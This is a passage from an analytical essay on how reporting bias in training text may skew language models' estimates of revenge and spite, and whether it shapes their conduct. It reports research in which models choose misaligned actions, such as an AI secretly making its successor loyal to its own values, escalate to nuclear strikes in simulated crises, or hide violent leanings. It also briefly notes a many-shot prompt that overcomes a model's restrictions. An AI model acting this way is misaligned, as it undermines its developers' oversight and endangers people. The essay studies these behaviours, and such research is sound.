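Kauf and colleagues tested events instead of objects. They gave five models pairs of sentences and checked whether each model gave the more plausible one a higher probability, so guessing would be right half the time. Some pairs contrasted a possible event with an impossible one, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Others contrasted a likely event with an unlikely one, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

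The models were right in 96% of the pairs with impossible events on average, and people were right in all of them. For unlikely events, the models' average fell to 78%, while people were right in 95% of the pairs. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but the largest, with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), reached only 84%.

Reporting bias predicts this gap because the number of times an event is mentioned depends on how often it happens multiplied by how likely writers are to mention it. Suppose that nannies tutor boys 1,000 times as often as boys tutor nannies, but that writers are 500 times as likely to mention a boy who tutors his nanny. The text would then mention the usual arrangement only twice as often as the odd one, which would give a model little evidence of which is more common. Laptops never buy teachers, so there are no real cases for writers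 to report, and such an event can appear in text only through fiction and jokes.

Kauf and colleagues offer reporting bias as one possible explanation for the gap, but there are others. "Bought" nearly always has a person or a company as its subject, so a model can reject a laptop as the buyer by learning which subjects the verb takes, without knowing anything about shopping. Individual words also strongly influenced the scores. A sentence with common words scored high and kept most of that score when the two people swapped roles. One of the most common failures was "The principal scolded the child", as most of the models gave a higher score to the child scolding the principal. Since nobody knows how often children scold principals, or how often writers mention it, the sentence pairs can't show how much of the gap comes from reporting bias.

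Revenge is like the nanny example, which contrasts likely and unlikely events, rather than the laptop example, which involves an impossible one. "The insulted man hit the waiter" and "The insulted man paid the waiter" are equally good English, and both things happen. A model's ability to rule out impossible events therefore doesn't help it judge how often each of these occurs.

### What captions never mention

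Kamath and colleagues argue that a larger model and a better prompt would not eventually remove the whole skew, at least for models that learn from captioned images. They tested four things that captions tend to omit: where objects are relative to each other, how many there are, what happens before or after the picture, and what is absent from it. For example, people captioning a photograph of a cat and a dog don't mention that there are no parrots.

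They compared 32 versions of OpenCLIP, an openly available model similar to CLIP, trained on 80 million to two billion captioned images. More data and larger models did not improve results on spatial position or the order of events. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing. Results on negation improved very slightly, and the error rate stayed at about 87%.

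Targeted data helped more, but it was far from solving the problem. When people wrote captions under ordinary instructions, 2% of the captions contained a negation and 2% included something about what came before or after. When the instructions asked for these things, the shares rose to 52% and 44%. The researchers lacked the resources to train a new model on captions like these, so they tested the idea on counting, using an existing data set. Further training on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, raised a model's accuracy from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7%.

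The title *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* is stronger than some of the paper's results. Commercial models from 2024 did very well on most of the same tests. OpenAI's o1, for example, scored 97.6% on position and 97.0% on before and after, though only 64.7% on negation. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't tell whether size or specially collected data made the difference. One comparison suggests it was the data. Qwen2-VL, with seven billion parameters, scored 98.3% on position, while LLaVA-1.5, with 13 billion, scored 61.7%.

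This doesn't contradict the result on colour, because people leave colour out of some phrases but still mention it often in others. The word "black" appears in 3.2% of the captions in LAION, against 0.1% for all expressions of position combined. Black shoes and a black horse are also much the same black, so a model can learn the colour from one and apply it to the other, whereas a scene before a game looks nothing like a scene before an exam.

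People hardly ever mention events or absences in captions without prompting, and letting a wrong pass involves both, because the wrong is an event and the lack of revenge is an absence. Still, a text corpus contains more about restraint than captions do about parrots, since people mention restraint in advice columns and researchers publish surveys about it. Covert spite leaves so little trace in text that a larger model trained on more of the same text may have nothing from which to learn how common it is.

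### Dangerous streets and other things that someone has counted

More recent studies ask models for judgements directly. People sometimes think an event is common because examples come easily to mind. *CogBias* (2026) raises the possibility that models likewise give too much weight to whatever is frequent or striking in their training data. Checking this requires an independent count by officials or researchers.

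In *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) asked seven models to rate from 1 to 10 how safe it is to walk alone at night in 186 neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles. They then compared the ratings with police records of violent crime. Every model tended to give lower ratings to neighbourhoods with more violent crime. The agreement was moderate, but better than one would expect if the models had learned only from murders that made the news.

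But the ratings also reflected reputation. In Los Angeles, all seven models rated neighbourhoods with more Hispanic residents as less safe than others with similar crime and income. The same test doesn't work in Chicago, because the neighbourhoods with the most Black residents also tend to have the most recorded crime.

The pattern remained when Nguyen and Lin accounted for how often each neighbourhood's name appears in Dolma, an openly available training corpus. What people write about a place therefore seems to matter more than how much they write. The models that were best at telling a city's neighbourhoods apart also showed the strongest demographic effect. When Nguyen and Lin gave coordinates instead of names, most of the models rated every neighbourhood almost the same, losing both the bias and the accuracy.

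These results show that models can rank neighbourhoods in roughly the right order, but because a rating from 1 to 10 has no unit, a model that overestimated crime tenfold everywhere could produce the same ratings.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to estimate population statistics, such as how many people have a given disease. For each estimate, the models also gave a range meant to have a 95% chance of containing the true value. Larger models were more accurate, but longer reasoning did not consistently help. The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model. So if a model estimates that people avenge between 2% and 4% of the wrongs they suffer, the narrow range is not evidence that the estimate is accurate.

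### When there is no figure to repeat

A language model can correctly give the number of American homicides in 2023 by repeating a figure that health officials publish and other writers copy, without judging how people behave. No official publishes the share of insults that people let pass, so a model has to estimate it from stories, advice and perhaps a few psychology papers, and reporting bias can distort that estimate. A correct homicide figure is therefore poor evidence that the model's estimate for insults is accurate.

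A model may also repeat a real figure that measures something else. For instance, when someone asks how often people avenge a wrong, it may give the Dutch lifetime share of one in four.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, show how different repeating a figure is from working one out. When a question stated the odds, for instance that an acceptance rate is 25%, all 16 of their models gave the stated figure back. When they asked about 60 situations without stated odds, such as whether somebody passes an exam, every model became inconsistent. Each estimated the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure, and Cho and Koshiyama calculated

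Skew = chance of success − (100 − chance of failure)

Fourteen models had average skews between +4.2 and +16.6, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimistic. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had average skews of −5.1 and −7.7, which count as pessimistic.

The formula doesn't really support those labels, because the skew is the amount by which the two answers add up to more than 100. A model that puts success at 70 and failure at 45 has a skew of +15, but so does one that puts success at 45 and failure at 70, which nobody would call optimistic. A positive skew means that the model tends to overrate whichever outcome it is asked about. Telling optimism from pessimism requires looking at the two answers separately. Cho and Koshiyama define further measures for this, but their ranking of the models uses the sum.

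If anything, that makes the finding more useful for revenge. A model might estimate a 30% chance that an insulted man takes revenge and an 80% chance that he doesn't. The implied chance of revenge is then 30% or 20%, depending on which question was asked. Small details can matter even more. When Cho and Koshiyama added one encouraging or one discouraging sentence to a situation, the estimates differed by 21 points for one of the two models they tested and 26 for the other.

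Post-training also changes the skew. When Cho and Koshiyama compared models before and after post-training, the skew fell in all five pairs from the Qwen family and rose in all four from the Llama family, by 15 to 41 points. An estimate from a finished chat model therefore reflects post-training as well as the training corpus.

### Too little malice

In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) found that models mention spite less often than people do, the opposite of what one would expect if models simply repeated the drama in their training text. In an earlier study by other researchers, 201 people read about Stephan, an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers and either reports them or keeps quiet. They then explained in their own words why he acted as he did. Depending on what Stephan did, 8.5% to 16.3% of the answers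 mentioned wanting to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. When Wu and Shi gave the same story to Gemma 4, a Google model, at most 1% of its answers mentioned such a motive.

The same held with rating scales and a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is cheating an insurer. When the doctor reported the colleague, Gemma and four recent Claude models all rated the doctor's intent to harm lower than people did, and rated the doctor's concern for others higher.

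Wu and Shi tested whether models recognise malice but leave it out of their ratings. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a motive from a model's internal activity, and applied them to Gemma just before it gave its rating. They put both the probe reading and the rating on a scale where 1 matches texts that state the motive outright and 0 matches texts that state the opposite motive. When the doctor reported the colleague inside the clinic, intent to harm came out at 0.10 internally and −0.02 in the rating, a difference small enough to be chance. The probes therefore detected no malice that was missing from Gemma's rating. The malice probe did work, since its reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when the story said that the doctor wanted to harm his colleague. Concern for others came out at 0.05 internally and 0.79 in the rating, so Gemma rated the doctor as far kinder than the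 probes indicated.

This does not prove that the models are wrong. Wu and Shi compared them with other people's opinions, and nobody knows how many real whistleblowers act out of spite. People may suspect spite more often than it occurs. The study also concerns why someone did a particular thing, not how often people do it.

When a sentence gave Stephan a grudge, Gemma named a hostile motive in 55% to 93% of its answers, whereas an irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair left the figure at 7% or less. Revenge always follows a grudge of some kind, so the answers with the grudge may be the more relevant ones. A model could underestimate malice in people who have no reason for it and overestimate it in people who do. Testing this would require giving people the story with the grudge too, and ideally knowing what people with grudges do.

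By contrast, GPT-3.5 exaggerated hostility between American groups sevenfold, though the questions and the models were different. Together, the two results show that models do not consistently overstate or understate hostility. A correction factor worked out for one model could make another model's estimate worse.

None of these studies compares a model's estimate of how often people take revenge with survey results. Researchers could make this comparison with a diary study whose results are not yet public, so that they could not be in any model's training data. They would ask models what share of a given kind of wrong people avenge within a month and, in a separate question, what share they don't. They would put the same questions to ordinary people. The diaries would then show whether the models' estimates were too high or too low, and whether they were less accurate than people's.

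## Whether models act on what is frequent in their training text

People's behavior affects a language model only through what they write. The two invented towns have the same text, so they would produce exactly the same model, even though one avenges 23% of wrongs and the other 0.3%. Likewise, if a diary study found that people avenge only one wrong in 1,600, that would not change the training text, so it would be no reason to conclude that models are less vengeful than the text suggests.

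Training a model on text full of revenge does not necessarily make it take revenge. For the text to have that effect, the frequency of revenge in it would have to shape what the model does, as well as what it predicts people will do.

Some text is itself behaviour, though. When someone insults a stranger in a comment section and the stranger insults them back, the corpus contains the retaliation and not just a report of it. A model can learn from such threads how people reply to insults. But the record is still skewed, because it leaves out everyone who read the insult and closed the page without replying.

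### Simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of a model run eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers scored the actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. They tested five models, with ten runs for each of three starting scenarios. All five escalated at first, and none showed a significant de-escalation over the two weeks. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10 to 26.

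People in similar wargames tend to be more cautious. Rivera and colleagues suggested that the models may have learned from scholarship on international relations, which mostly analyses how nations escalate rather than how they back down. If so, reporting bias in the training text would have affected how the models acted. They offered this as a hypothesis for others to test, since they had little or no information about what the models had learned from. The hypothesis doesn't easily explain why GPT-4 was among the least escalatory models, since it presumably learned from much of the same scholarship as GPT-3.5. The prompts also described some nations as wanting to change the world order, so even the neutral scenario contained a reason for conflict.

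One of the five, GPT-4-Base, had no post-training. Nuclear attacks made up 7% of its actions in the neutral scenario, compared with 0.2% for GPT-3.5 and none for GPT-4. This is consistent with the idea that training text makes models aggressive and post-training reduces the aggression, but a model without post-training also follows instructions poorly. Picking at random from the 27 actions would select each one 3.7% of the time, so some of those attacks may reflect random choice more than aggression.

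Three studies from 2026 happen to include the same model, GPT-5.2:

- Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. None of the models ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing.
- Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to advise states in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation.
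- Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move of a board game against a rival who could not retaliate. The prompt said that the leadership expected to win and did not mention civilians.

| | Situation | GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One piece of advice to a real state, five options | Under 2% of answers |
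| Payne | Long crisis, no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Crisis with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Last move, no retaliation possible | 93–100% of runs |

The rows use different units, and a long game offers many more chances to use a weapon than a single question does. Payne's deadlines also came with different crises, so the deadlines may not account for the whole change. But GPT-5.2 had the same training in every row, so the overall frequency of nuclear war in its training text cannot explain why it almost never recommended a strike in one study and almost always did in another.

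War rates in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) changed in the same way. Across four models, 65% of the basic games ended in war. The share fell to 42.5% when the models could communicate, and rose to 100% when the game had a known length of exactly ten periods.

Text may still shape how a model plays a particular role. Jensen and colleagues found that models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. According to *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), simulations of this kind recover patterns in the training data about how actors are expected to behave, not real political psychology. That is plausible for North Korea, whose threats get a lot of coverage. But Jensen and colleagues point out that some of the differences may be strategically appropriate. Of the answers for China that they read closely,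 a quarter cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. They also found the answers unstable, since a model asked the same escalation question five times gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases.

Touchent found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones when Alpha, the country it advised, was already winning. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese.

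Touchent conjectures that Japanese text associates nuclear weapons with different things than English text does. Japanese Wikipedia, for instance, has articles on the pianos and streetcars that survived the atomic bombs, and English Wikipedia has no equivalents. If this is right, text that often mentions an atrocity can make a model less willing to commit one, because the text focuses on the victims. Someone who counted mentions would then wrongly predict that the model was more willing. The same could be true of revenge, since many accounts of it focus on the harm it did.

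But the conjecture has problems. Sonnet's launches also fell to zero in French when Alpha was winning, although France has never suffered a nuclear attack. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent also could not inspect any model's training text.

### Thrillers and office email

A model that predicts text well learns different rates of revenge for different kinds of text, such as a high rate for thrillers and a very low one for office emails. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 wrongs in thrillers, of which characters avenge 700, and 1,000 wrongs in office emails, of which people avenge ten. Revenge then follows 35.5% of all the wrongs in the corpus, but a good predictor would put the chance of revenge at 70% in a thriller and 1% in an email.

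If the developer doubled the number of thrillers, revenge would follow 47% of the wrongs in the corpus, but the prediction for office email would stay at 1%. Extra violent fiction therefore matters less for a model whose predictions depend on the kind of text.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that Qwen 2.5 models responded to the kind of game they were playing but missed its details. In the game, each of four players decides how much to put into a shared pot. Human players usually start by giving about half of what they have and give less as the rounds go by, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. The models cooperated more when the prompt described a game of indefinite length than when it described one with a fixed end. However, they ignored which round they were in, so they did not reduce their contributions in the last one.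 Teo concludes that the models retrieve a way of playing that goes with the category of game, rather than working out their moves from the specific game.

Context offers less protection when a situation resembles several kinds of text, or none. Suppose a user insults an AI agent that controls the user's calendar and bank account. People have written little about real cases of this. The agent might behave like a polite customer service clerk, or like a machine in a film that turns on its owner. Which one could depend on what the training text contains about AI systems in particular.

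### Changing the training text

The most direct way to test whether training text shapes a model's conduct is to change the text and train the model again. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one version on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems misbehaved in one version's documents and behaved well in the other's.

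They then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers intended. In one situation, an AI designing its successor could secretly make the successor loyal to the values of the AI designing it. The artificial documents covered some of these situations, so the researchers kept others out of the documents to see whether the effect would spread to them. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action before post-training.

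| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% |
| Misbehaving AIs added only at the end | 74% | 68% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% |
| Well-behaved AIs added only at the end | 1% | 1% |

Descriptions of AI systems in the training corpus clearly changed how the models answered as AI systems. Adding 0.5 billion tokens of documents only at the end of training had a larger effect than adding about 5.5 billion tokens throughout, so when something appears in training can matter more than how often it appears.

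Part of the effect survived post-training. The researchers gave all the versions the same post-training, then tested them with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The version trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. The version trained on text about misbehaving AIs throughout ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, although it had been more misaligned before post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has had many examples of it. But bad examples added late in training left a lasting increase in misalignment.

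The researchers varied what the text said about AI systems, not about human revenge, and asked the models to answer as AI systems. If a model is influenced by descriptions of the character it is playing, stories about vengeful robots may affect an AI assistant more than stories about vengeful husbands. The models were also far smaller than current ones, and they chose between two written options, which is not the same as acting.

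Tice and colleagues also tried fiction. They rewrote out-of-copyright novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, to give the characters a loyal AI companion. These stories improved the models' choices only a little, and much less than the artificial documents did. One possible reason is that most of a novel is about other characters, scenery and plot. Another is that the documents were more like the test questions. Either way, a corpus with many revenge novels might influence an AI assistant less than its share of words suggests.

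The models also took a personality test that includes a question about revenge. A user asks whether it is okay to destroy the business of someone who has damaged theirs, and the possible replies range from talking it over to hacking into the rival's systems. The results are averages over many questions, so they don't show how the models answered this one. The lowest scores for traits such as psychopathy came from a version trained on filtered text plus the documents about misbehaving AIs, which doesn't fit well with the idea that models simply copy what is most frequent in their training text.

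An experiment on revenge could use the same design. Researchers would train matched models on corpora with accounts of human revenge removed, left alone or doubled. They would then mistreat each model, once while it acted as an AI assistant and once while it played a character in a story. If doubling the accounts changed only the character's behavior, the frequency of human revenge in text would tell us little about how assistants behave.

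### Inherited plots

In *The Storyteller in the Model*, Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026) review research on language models and propose that models learn the shape of stories, including heroes, antagonists and rising tension, as well as their content. On this view, a long conversation may drift towards conflict because that is how stories develop.

Some of the evidence fits this theory poorly. Rigby and colleagues cite a study in which models played characters less convincingly the more villainous they were. The researchers who ran it mostly blamed safety training, while Rigby and colleagues suggest that kind characters dominate the training text. But if the training text can explain both drift towards conflict and a preference for kindness, it is hard to say what would count against the theory. They also cite a technique in which a prompt packed with examples of forbidden behaviour gradually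 overcomes a model's restrictions, which shows that the content of a conversation can strongly affect what a model does, whatever was in its training text.

They make testable predictions, such as that signs of story roles in a model's answers should increase as a conversation gets longer. They acknowledge that no study they reviewed isolates the effect of story patterns. They also raise the main objection, that post-training changes a model so much that its behaviour is difficult to trace to the stories in its corpus. The experiment by Tice and colleagues partly supports this objection, since post-training reversed one effect of the text but left another in place.

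A model's choices can differ widely from its predictions, as a questionnaire about everyday conflict shows. Myers and Gao (2025), in *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs*, described ten provocations to six models and told them to answer as a person of a given race, age and American county. When the models picked from ten responses, ranging from ignoring the provocation to hitting the other person, they consistently picked the most passive ones.

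Myers and Gao then measured the probability that five models assigned to various written replies. A violent reply was the most probable in 77% of cases for one DeepSeek model, 51% for a small Mistral model and 13% for Llama 3.1. They conclude that models camouflage violent tendencies.

Alternatively, post-training may have changed what the models choose more than what they predict people will write. The probability of a reply also depends on its wording, as Kauf and colleagues found with common words, so a blunt threat could score higher than a careful refusal to fight for reasons unrelated to violence. Because the models were answering as somebody else, even a real leaning towards violence might be a prediction about that person. Myers and Gao did not measure how often such replies occur in the training text, so we can't tell from their results where the leaning came from.

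### Paying to hurt someone

Laboratory games come closer to testing revenge and spite, because a player has to give something up to harm another. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared four models with 1,017 people in a game about fairness. One player divides 30 points with another. An observer who has 10 points can give up as many as nine of them, depending on the round, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero.

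All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the split became more unfair, and less as the price of punishing rose. The models' punishment jumped as soon as the split went from 15:15 to 16:14 and then stayed high. Price affected the models less, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more. Asking the models to report their emotions also made them punish more, so a small change in the prompt affected their behavior here too.

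This is consistent with writers over-reporting punishment and models copying them, since a story about someone who accepts a 16:14 split without complaint would be dull. But post-training that rewards models for objecting to unfairness could have the same result, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

Nobody had wronged the observer, so the punishment was not revenge. It does meet the definition of spite, since the observer gives up points to harm someone and gains none in return. But the models punished far less often when the split was fair, which suggests that they were enforcing a rule.
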